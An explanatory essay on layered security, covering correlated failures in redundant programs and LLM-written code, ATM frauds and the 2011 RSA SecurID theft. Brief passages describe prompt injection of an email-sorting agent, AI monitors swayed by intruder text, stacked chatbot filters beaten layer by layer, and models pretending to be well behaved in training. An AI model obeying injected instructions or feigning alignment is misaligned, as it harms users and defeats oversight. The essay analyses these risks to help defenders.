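# How human and machine weaknesses combine in the security of AI systems

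## Human weaknesses, machine weaknesses and layered defence

Securing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means protecting it from theft and misuse, and keeping it from doing harm. The asset being protected is often a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The asset may also be money, login secrets or other people's computers that a model could reach. Companies divide this work between people and machines. For example, an engineer decides who may log in, one program checks the login, another records what happened, and someone should read the record.

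A common claim, and one that is hard to deny, is that AI systems have both human and machine weaknesses, and that an intruder can use either kind or combine them. It is much less clear how the two interact. If a careless employee and a faulty program are independent failures, a company can quickly become very safe by adding safeguards. But if one failure makes the other more likely, or a single wrong belief causes both, a company with five safeguards may have little more protection than a company with one.

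The trade press mostly just asserts the claim. David Schwed, an executive at an AI infrastructure company, argues in CyberScoop's *AI security’s ‘Great Wall’ problem* that attackers bypass strong defences by targeting the people who control access. Stu Sjouwerman, founder of the security-training company KnowBe4, goes further in SecurityWeek's *Mitigating AI Threats* and argues that human behaviour makes AI's technical weaknesses worse. Both may well be right, but these are opinion pieces by people in the industry, and neither measures how the two kinds of weakness interact.

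### Two kinds of weakness

A human weakness lets an attacker into a system through a person. Cash machines provide good examples. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) lists many ways British and other banks lost money through them.

Some cases involved deception. In 1992 criminals set up a market stall in High Wycombe, England, where customers who thought they were paying for goods typed their PINs into a terminal the criminals controlled. This is social engineering, which means getting past a safeguard by deceiving or pressuring a person. Other cases were honest mistakes. One bank wrote to its cardholders suggesting that they disguise the PIN as a four-letter word in a grid of letters and carry the grid with the card. Only about two dozen words would fit a given grid, so a thief with three tries had about a one in eight chance of guessing the PIN, compared with one in 3,333 by blind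 guessing. Some cases involved neglect, as when bank staff left secret encryption keys in open correspondence files. Others involved betrayal. A maintenance engineer at a Scottish bank fitted a cash machine with a device that recorded customers' details, then looted their accounts. The engineer was an insider, someone with legitimate access who misuses it or lets others use it.

A machine weakness is a way into a system through its software, hardware, configuration or, for an AI model, its behaviour. A software flaw can be a simple programming error, like the one that led a small institution to issue the same PIN to every customer. A flaw unknown to those who could fix it is called a zero-day. A configuration weakness can exist even when the software works as its makers intended. Programmers at another bank never set up the master keys for its encryption software, so technicians could work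 out customers' PINs on test equipment. Some of the technicians then charged local criminals for this service, which added a human weakness to the machine one.

AI adds a machine weakness that resembles a human one. Suppose a company asks an agent, an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, to sort the office email. One message tells the agent to forward some confidential files, and it does. This is usually called prompt injection. It works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Schwed says that whoever can influence what an agent reads can influence what it does, often without any malicious software.

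An agent can be fooled this way even if its code has no errors, much as a clerk can believe a plausible caller. But a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next, while a text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on other copies. This difference matters for layered defence because a company may run thousands of copies.

### AI as asset, guard and intruder

AI can be the target of an attack, as when thieves try to steal a model's weights. It can be part of the defence, as when companies use models to read logs, screen requests or monitor other models. It can also be the intruder, either because a criminal directs it or because an agent gains access its operators did not want it to have.

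Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), the American telecommunications company's yearly study of data breaches, provides some evidence on how criminals use AI. In the underlying data, the median attacker sought or used AI help with 15 documented techniques, and some with 40 or 50. Most of the resulting malware did what existing malware already did. Under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. The report covers breaches only up to October 2025, and models have become far more capable since, so these findings may understate criminals' current use of AI.

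One system can have more than one of these roles. An agent that holds passwords and reviews other agents' work is both a target for theft and part of the defence, and if somebody persuades it to misuse the passwords, it becomes an intruder as well. Using a model as a monitor also adds a weakness to the defence, because an intruder can write text to influence the model that reads it.

### Slices of cheese

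The standard answer to all these weaknesses is defence in depth, which means protecting an asset with several layers so that it isn't lost when one fails. A layer is any safeguard meant to block or detect an intruder.

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason's research on accidents. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how the picture took shape over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) sets out the mature version for doctors. Dangerous technologies have many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people, such as pilots and control-room operators, or on procedures. Ideally each layer would be solid, but in practice each is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually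 does no harm. Harm comes when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and something dangerous passes through.

Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures. Examples include understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts and rules that nobody can follow. These conditions can lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. Reason says nearly every accident involves both active failures and latent conditions.

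Human and machine weaknesses can be hard to separate. An alarm that staff have learned to ignore is at once a faulty device, a bad purchasing decision and a human habit. Drawing defences as separate slices also hides the problems they share. Understaffing can open holes in several slices, because the same tired team may configure the software, review the changes and read the alerts.

People who use the Swiss cheese model do not always agree on what it means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, questioned 85 people, mostly in health-care quality work, who said they knew the model well. Of these, 89% agreed that plugging a hole makes a system safer, but only 32% said the same of adding a slice. The sample was self-selected, so the exact percentages matter little. In computer security, people are probably more tempted to buy another layer of defence than to fix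 the holes in the layers they have.

### The arithmetic of independent layers

The appeal of adding slices is easy to see in numbers. Take three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely, the chance that all three miss the same attack is the product of the separate chances:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

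Together, the three mediocre safeguards let through 0.1% of attacks, or one in a thousand. A fourth would reduce that to one in ten thousand.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Whether or not they do, the chance that an attack gets past all three is the chance that the first layer misses it, times the chance that the second misses it given that the first has, times the chance that the third misses it given that both others have. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks, the second misses half of those, and the third misses half of what remains. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of attacks get through, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected if the layers were independent. If all three layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

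A common cause is a single fault, belief or condition that defeats several layers at once, and even a rare one can greatly increase the combined miss rate. Suppose that in 1% of attacks something disables all three layers together, and that otherwise they fail independently, with each layer still missing 10% of attacks overall. The combined miss rate is then about 1.07%, roughly eleven times the 0.1% given by the product rule. A fourth layer of the same kind lowers it only to about 1.01%. Testing the layers one at a time won't reveal the problem, because each will still show a 10% miss rate.

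Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts at one layer of an AI system and spreads to others, as when a poisoned document leads the system to take an action. Their layers are stages in handling information rather than safeguards, but failures can spread between safeguards in the same way.

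Sometimes one safeguard hides the failure of another. One small institution gave all its customers the same PIN, and nobody noticed for a considerable time because strict handling rules prevented employees from seeing any PIN letter except their own. How often layers fail together in practice has to be measured by experiment. The classic evidence comes from programs that were written separately but failed on the same inputs.

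### An opponent who chooses

Reason built the Swiss cheese model to explain accidents, which are unintended. Perneger writes that the holes open and close at random, and that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". This makes it less suited to burglary, which is deliberate.

Of a thousand different kinds of attack, one on average will get past all three independent layers. That would be good protection if attacks arrived at random, like equipment faults. But an opponent who can find out which kind gets through will use it every time, and the layers give almost no protection against that opponent. The 10% miss rates were averages over attacks that somebody had already thought of, so they are a poor guide to how often the layers will miss an attack chosen because it works.

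Persistence helps the intruder too. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an intruder who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike an accident, an intruder can also wait for a hole to open, such as during a holiday or a hurried software update, or open one by deceiving or bribing whoever is responsible for that layer.

For a defender, the average miss rate therefore matters less than whether any path leads through every layer, and how many tries an intruder gets before somebody notices and reacts. A four-digit PIN has only ten thousand possibilities, but it protects a bank account tolerably well because the machine stops a thief after three guesses. The bank that recommended the letter grids kept the three-guess limit but destroyed the secrecy on which it depended.

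### What went wrong at the banks

Anderson's study is one of the better-documented accounts of how a layered security system fails under real attack. In 1992 hundreds of bank customers began a joint lawsuit in London over "phantom withdrawals", debits they said they had not made. According to *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015), the case eventually grew to 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million. The plaintiffs hired Anderson as an expert. His evidence came from interviews with former bank employees and criminals, statements by plaintiffs and other victims, published accounts, and his own experience designing encryption equipment for the financial industry.

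The equipment makers had worried about clever technical attacks, above all on the encryption. Anderson found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures. Only two of the cases that illustrated the technical threats the makers feared most had led to actual losses, and Anderson thought both could just as easily be classed as implementation errors.

The original design aim was that no systematic fraud should be possible unless at least two bank employees conspired. This is the purpose of two-person control, the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action. Most banks do not seem to have achieved it. Branch managers who should each have typed in half of a secret key were happy to give both halves to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing about while the engineer serviced the machine, and many older managers thought typing beneath them. At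 one bank, three departments enforced strict two-person control over unissued cards and PINs, and thefts stayed low. Then a protégé of the deputy managing director abolished the procedure by circular to save money, and losses rose tenfold. The managers who could see what was happening kept quiet to protect their careers.

One theft shows how human and machine weaknesses can combine. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. A quirk in the bank's software let the clerk keep the withdrawals off the customer's statements. When the customer complained anyway, the bank did not believe her, and it learned the truth only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed.

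The English banks also had a reason for their disbelief. They held that a computer security problem would scatter disputed withdrawals at random across the country. Most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks blamed careless customers. But theft by branch staff also shows up near the customer's home, so the more the staff stole, the more the complaints seemed to confirm that the system was sound. Complaints should have been a separate layer of defence that revealed when all the others had failed, but a single false belief led the banks to dismiss them in advance. This is a common cause in the sense given above, and better encryption would not have fixed it.

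Anderson's "most" is an expert's judgement based on cases he collected, without a sample or a count, and he was working for one side of a lawsuit. Good figures did not exist. A British minister claimed in 1992 that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash-machine transactions, or one in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the litigation, the official figure rose in steps to one in 34,000, and Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. He contrasts the secrecy about these errors with aviation, where investigators publish the causes of crashes and pilots learn from them.

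The cases support fairly strongly the conclusion that one very good layer adds little security when the procedures around it are bad. They do not support the broader claim that people are weaker than machines, though readers often interpret the finding that way. Many of Anderson's "implementation errors" were programmers' mistakes that remained in software for years.

### What the breach figures count

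For larger-scale figures, most writers cite Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and finds a human element in 62% of them. The share was 60% the year before, and Verizon considers the difference too small to deserve much analysis.

The 62% figure covers only the non-intentional human element, so it excludes deliberate betrayal by insiders. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) had dropped malicious insiders from the measure to show what security training could affect. That year the figure was 68% without them and would have been 76% with them.

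DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition: abuse of login credentials in 32% of breaches, social actions such as deceptive emails in 23%, errors in 14%, and people interacting with malicious software in 7%. These add up to 76%, more than that year's total of 60%, because one breach can fall under several categories. Credential abuse, the largest category, is also the least clearly a human failing, since a password can leak through no fault of its owner.

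The other 38% of breaches cannot be attributed to machine weaknesses alone. Verizon also reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, but that percentage excludes breaches due to error or insider misuse, so it cannot be subtracted from or directly compared with the 62%. Many of the exploited flaws were also still open because people had not fixed them. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair was 43 days. A breach through a flaw left open for six weeks is counted as exploitation of a vulnerability, even though the organisation's delay contributed to it.

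Verizon acknowledges that the breaches in its data are a convenience sample, drawn from whatever police forces, insurers, forensic firms and others contribute, and that the data can show correlation at best. A breach counts as involving the "human element" if a person's action formed part of it, even if the breach might have succeeded without that action. The total also doesn't show how many intruders needed both a human weakness and a machine weakness, which would be the most useful figure here.

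## Programs written separately that failed on the same inputs

Breach records cannot show how often two safeguards fail together, because researchers cannot rerun a break-in many times, as they can a program. The classic evidence on independent failure comes from a test of 27 programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind N-version programming, that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the majority answer wins. This is defence in depth against programmers' mistakes, since one version's error does no harm if the others get the answer right.

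Engineers were already relying on separately written programs. A pair of them controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used pairs for signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates suggested buying cheap versions by mail order from hobbyists and voting on their outputs to remove errors. All of this depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson doubted that they would, because people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone.

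### One million test cases

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program checked simulated radar reflections against fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and determined whether to launch an interceptor.

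The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and gave each of them fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A program had to produce 241 values for each case, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

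Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1% of the total.

But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same input. Exactly two failed in 551 of these cases and exactly three in 343. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Some overlap would happen by luck, so the question is how much. Call the programs' individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇. If they fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given case is

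P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance P₁ that exactly one fails follows in the same way, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would give about 126 joint failures over a million cases, but the actual number was ten times that. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap in standard deviations, was 100.5, and a value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

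The effect is even clearer in single pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3, so there would probably be none. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

The failures usually came from subtle mistakes in geometry or arithmetic. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle they form at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in pure mathematics but gives wrong results in borderline cases on a machine with limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed these errors on gaps in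 the students' understanding, since the specification was clear on both points. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs.

### The critics and the reply

The result annoyed supporters of the technique, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent it, and several of his former students. They said Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. UCLA's own experiment, with six versions of a flight-control program, had found 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

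Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the vote then goes wrong. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had published no failure rates and no test of independence, so its results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's.

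The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. The reply points out that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the average program failed on only 0.07% of cases, a much lower rate than in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported one. The critics also complained that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ, compared with UCLA's 64 pages. But the longer document seems to have left less room, because much of it specified which algorithms and intermediate values to use.

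The reply is one side of a bad-tempered argument, but one point in it doesn't depend on whose methods were better. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Some of the criticism is still valid, because the programmers were students and their programs ran to a few hundred lines, while real control systems can run to millions. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs, and they had never claimed that voting was useless. According to the reply, groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for a single program, a seventeenfold improvement. If the same programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.0001%. An engineer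 who assumed independence would therefore have got a real benefit but overestimated it by a factor of about forty.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offers an explanation of how people who never spoke to each other can write programs that fail on the same inputs. It considers the whole population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that fail on it. An easy input has θ near 0, and an input on which half of the programs fail has θ = 0.5.

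Now pick two programs at random. Nobody has copied anybody, so on a particular input x both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall chance of joint failure, average this over all the inputs that turn up in use:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs and Var the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term on the right is what the product rule predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard, which is rarely true of anything people find difficult.

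Suppose a tenth of inputs are tricky, each program has a 10% chance of failing on any tricky input (θ = 0.1), and no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as many. This is because one program's failure shows that the input was tricky, which raises the chance that the other also failed from 1% to 10%.

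In this example, a majority vote among three programs fails on 0.28% of inputs, compared with 1% for a single program and 0.03% if the programs failed independently. Voting makes things worse on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If θ = 0.6, a single program fails 60% of the time and a majority of three fails about 65%, because the wrong programs outvote the right one.

A common cause is the extreme case, where θ is close to 1 for some inputs. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The English banks' false belief about disputed withdrawals had a similar effect, because every official who held it would dismiss the same complaints.

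The model is much more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it, because nobody knows θ for all the inputs to a real system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's 2001 review, *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that using diverse versions clearly brings some gain in reliability, but that experts disagree about how much, and that the gain for any particular system is hard to work out. Testing helps only up to a point. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

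### Different methods, and an opponent again

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if they come from different development methods, and showed that using diverse methods lowers the chance of joint failure. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both fail becomes

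E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The extra term is now a covariance instead of a variance. It is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In a variant of the earlier example, each method fails only on its own tenth of the inputs, a tenth of the time, and the two tenths don't overlap. Each method still fails on 1% of all inputs, but the two never fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in ten thousand.

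The formula also applies when one or both methods are people. A person and a machine will make a good pair if they find different cases hard. A program can compare a million login records, but may not flag a well-formed request to pay a supplier who doesn't exist. A colleague in accounts may spot the fake supplier at once, but would get bored and do badly with the login records. A mediocre scanner and a mediocre accountant might together catch more than two excellent scanners or two careful accountants.

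Two checks that together miss fewer attacks than independence predicts can still be beaten by an intruder who chooses the attack. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of attack. A scanner always misses 20 of them and a human reviewer always misses 20, but only one kind gets past both. If attacks arrive at random, the pair misses 1% of them, a quarter of the 4% that independence predicts, but it misses every attack by an intruder who uses only that one kind.

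Negative covariance still helps against an opponent, because there are usually fewer cases where both fail, and looking for them takes time and may attract attention. A defender should look for them before the opponent does. Knight and Leveson made a similar suggestion in 1986, writing that hardware designers search for common failure modes and redesign to remove them, and that software may need the same.

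### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI has made it cheap to produce separate versions of a program. A company can ask ten models for the same program, or have one model write code and another review it. Researchers have now measured whether the models' mistakes are at all independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts at the original specification, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case entry test, and 27 of those never failed in a million test cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

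The excess of 3.7 times is misleadingly low compared with the students' factor of ten, because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected overlap. Within a single programming language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times the expected number. Most of them came from one geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, many programs drew the circle through all three, which is often too big.

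Voting helped here too. The researchers tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the 387 comes from the one very bad program, which two better programs can easily outvote. Voting helped much less against the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so a group either avoided the shared mistake or had nearly all the failures it could cause. None of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so for this task choosing the best agent would have worked better than a vote among three chosen at random.

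A single specification provides limited evidence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They excluded problems that nearly all or almost none of the programs solved. About 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is bad for security because an intruder would try edge cases first.

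Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered most, the programming language mattered a little, and the style of prompt made almost no difference. So a company that runs one model twice, the second time with instructions to be creative or to think step by step, probably shouldn't count it as two layers.

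The models in both experiments are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may still be shared. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If this trend has continued, adding another similar layer brings less and less benefit, even as each layer improves.

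Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this to security work, where one family of models may write the code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. Ghanem argues that a model tends to miss the kinds of flaws it tends to write, because the same training shaped both tendencies. Using a second vendor's model may not fix this, since vendors train on much of the same public code. Ghanem reports no new experiment and acknowledges that nobody has measured joint failure across all three jobs.

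Ghanem offers a simple test of whether a reviewer's mistakes are independent of the builder's. It divides how often the reviewer misses the builder's flaws by how often it misses flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the two are independent. If a reviewing model misses 10% of the planted flaws but 30% of the builder's, the ratio is 3, and three times as many flaws get through as a calculation assuming independence would predict. The same test works for a human reviewer, whose independence can disappear if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own. Conventional tools, such as programs that check mathematically whether code meets its specification, don't share a language model's tendencies, so they work well alongside one, but they can't check whether the specification itself is right.

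### Stacking safeguards on AI models

AI companies also combine techniques intended to make a model behave safely, and these can share weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail. Three are cheap and fit easily into how companies train models today. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another trains it on an AI's ratings, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

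These three share almost all their failure conditions. For example, all three can fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to be well behaved, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A company that used all three might think it had three layers of protection when it had something closer to one.

Debate and representation engineering were a more promising pair. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, but representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge being able to follow the argument, and two AIs can't undermine it by colluding. Still, six of the seven techniques, including these two, rely on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

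Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is informed guesswork. They scored the techniques by reasoning about them, without running any, and someone else might fill in the table differently. The table records each failure condition only as present or absent, so it can't be used to calculate a covariance. But the analysis addresses the right question, whether the techniques would fail together, which a list of a company's safeguards usually doesn't.

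Some experimental evidence suggests that different safeguards can complement each other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from an AI model's training data. The resulting model had less knowledge of the subject and was hard to retrain on it, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Adding a second safeguard, which trains a model to break off harmful answers, gave better protection than either safeguard alone. Littlewood and Miller's model would lead us to expect this, because one safeguard limits the AI model's knowledge and the other limits its use of information it receives.

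Other combinations have held up less well against determined attackers. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that attackers could defeat a chatbot's stacked filters layer by layer.

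## The 2011 theft of RSA's login-token secrets and the attack on Lockheed Martin

Separate companies can also share a weakness if they buy a safeguard from the same supplier. In March 2011 intruders stole secrets from RSA, an American security company whose products thousands of organisations used to check who was logging in. Two months later somebody used the stolen data in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which says it lost nothing.

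### The token and its seed

RSA's SecurID token was a small device, often carried on a key ring, with a screen showing a number that kept changing. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), a post on Columbia University's computer-science website, gives a simplified account of how it worked. Each token contained a clock and a secret key, usually called its seed. Every 30 to 60 seconds it combined the two into a new code:

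code = H(K, T)

K is the seed, T is the time, and H is a scrambling function that nobody should be able to reverse, so seeing a code doesn't reveal the seed. To log in, an employee typed a username, the current code and a PIN. The employer's server looked up the seed of the employee's token, did the same calculation, and let the employee in if the codes matched and the PIN was right.

The PIN and the token look like independent layers because a caller who tricks an employee out of the PIN still lacks the token, and a pickpocket who takes the token still lacks the PIN. But the server receives only a number from the token, and anyone with the token's seed can calculate that number anywhere. Copying the seed is therefore as good as stealing the token, and the owner doesn't notice anything missing.

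RSA made the tokens, so it had handled the seeds before its customers did. Each of its about 35,000 SecurID customers could guard its own copy of its seeds well and still not be safe. A columnist in SecurityWeek described a company that kept its seeds offline, hardened its SecurID server, restricted who could administer it and watched it for fraud. None of those precautions protected the copies at RSA, so after the theft the company called rival suppliers to ask what switching would involve. One theft from RSA could weaken the same layer of security at thousands of organisations.

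### How the secrets got out

The intruders first broke into a company that did business with RSA. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, said they did this specifically to reach RSA, Channel Daily News reported in 2012. Sam Curry, RSA's chief technology officer in 2011, said ten years later in Malicious Life's two-part podcast *RSA Breach* that the partner worked in human resources, had much weaker security than RSA, and regularly exchanged recruitment spreadsheets with it.

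The intruders then sent emails with the subject "2011 Recruitment Plan" and a spreadsheet attached. Only four employees received them, according to eWeek's *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*. The mail system put the message in the junk folder, but one employee took it out and opened the attachment, RSA's Uri Rivner wrote in a blog post quoted in Dark Reading's *RSA SecureID Attack Began With Excel File Rigged With Flash Zero-Day*.

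The spreadsheet exploited a zero-day in Adobe's Flash software, so prompt updating would not have helped. Adobe acknowledged the flaw on 14 March, three days before RSA announced the theft (Krebs on Security, 2011). According to Virus Bulletin (2011), the intruders used the first computer they controlled to gain wider access and reach more valuable machines. They then copied files to an outside server, which they later wiped to remove evidence.

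RSA had a tool that should have stopped encrypted data from leaving. Dave Castignola, an RSA vice-president at the time, told Malicious Life that the tool had become corrupted and let the data through. An employee noticed that the outgoing traffic looked wrong and shut down production, which interrupted the transfer about halfway through. RSA then took nearly three days to confirm what had been stolen.

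The employee's mistake in opening the attachment was only one of several connected failures, though RSA's security chief, Eddie Schwartz, told reporters that "the human still is the weak link in everything," according to Route Fifty (2012). The break-in at the partner made the email believable, which made the mistake more likely, and the mistake would have done little harm without the flaw in Flash. A person caught the theft after the machine meant to stop it had failed.

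RSA also probably could not have counted on all four recipients ignoring the email. If each had only a 10% chance of opening it, the chance that at least one would was 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. RSA did not punish the employee who opened the email. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Coviello (2011) drew the more useful lesson that organisations cannot prevent every mistake and should assume that intruders will get in.

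Curry also describes a human decision that may have mattered more. RSA's analysts had been watching a group of about eight intruders, who kept regular office hours and took predictable lunch breaks. The analysts thought they had the group "boxed in", so they left it in the network to learn more and planned to evict it on the 15th of the month. Then they found a second, far more skilled group that had hacked the first. It is unclear from the podcast how these events fit with the theft, so an earlier eviction might not have saved the data. Watching intruders is a reasonable tactic only if the defenders are right about how many there are.

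### Why a supplier keeps secrets within reach

The obvious place to keep secrets this valuable is a machine with no network connection. RSA did not say in its open letter of 17 March 2011 where it kept its seeds or how it isolated them. But the attackers took the SecurID data out through RSA's network, so any isolation was incomplete.

*The RSA SecurID Problem*, written soon after the announcement and without inside knowledge, gives good business reasons why RSA might have kept copies of the tokens' secret seeds. The factory has to put a seed in each token and record which token got it, so some computer must hold both the seeds and the records. Customers also sometimes lose their own records, which locks out all their employees, and a supplier with a spare copy can restore access. The post says such copies should be kept offline, encrypted and under strong physical protection.

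A supplier might also calculate every seed from one master secret and the token's serial number. This avoids storing millions of seeds, but the master secret is hard to keep offline, because some customer will always need a seed calculated from it. Anyone who stole the master secret could calculate the seed of any such token from its serial number.

The post did not accuse RSA of any of this, and suggested that the weakness lay in the administrative software instead. RSA's later actions are weak evidence that production was involved. It interrupted token distribution after the theft, and Coviello said in 2012 that it had "totally revamped manufacturing and distribution processes". But any sensible company would stop shipping tokens while it feared that their seeds had leaked, as the blog Securology (2011) pointed out.

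Still, it is easy to understand why people weaken isolation. The seeds can become reachable from the internet without anyone intending it, once one person decides that a locked-out customer shouldn't wait for an employee to walk to a locked room and another decides that the factory needs its data on time. The British branch managers who gave both halves of a secret key to the maintenance engineer were also saving themselves trouble. An isolated store needs to come with a way to do the ordinary work that isolation obstructs, or people will probably build their own.

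### A warning with few details

Once RSA had confirmed the theft, one executive pointed out that no law or contract required the company to tell anyone. Coviello insisted on disclosure, and RSA announced the theft 21 hours later. In its letter, RSA said the stolen information did not allow a successful direct attack on SecurID customers, but could weaken their protection "as part of a broader attack".

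The distinction had some basis. To log in with a stolen seed, an intruder would also need to know which customer and user had the token, and the user's PIN. Securosis' *A Different Take on the Defense Contractor/RSA Breach Miasma* called this "Hard, but not impossible." But attackers can often get usernames and PINs through social engineering. A customer whose seeds had leaked was again relying on a short password, possibly without knowing it.

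IEEE Spectrum's *Lockheed Martin Cyber Attack* quotes a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency soon decided the tokens were not enough on their own for access to critical infrastructure. Defence contractors, including Lockheed, began asking employees for an extra personal password.

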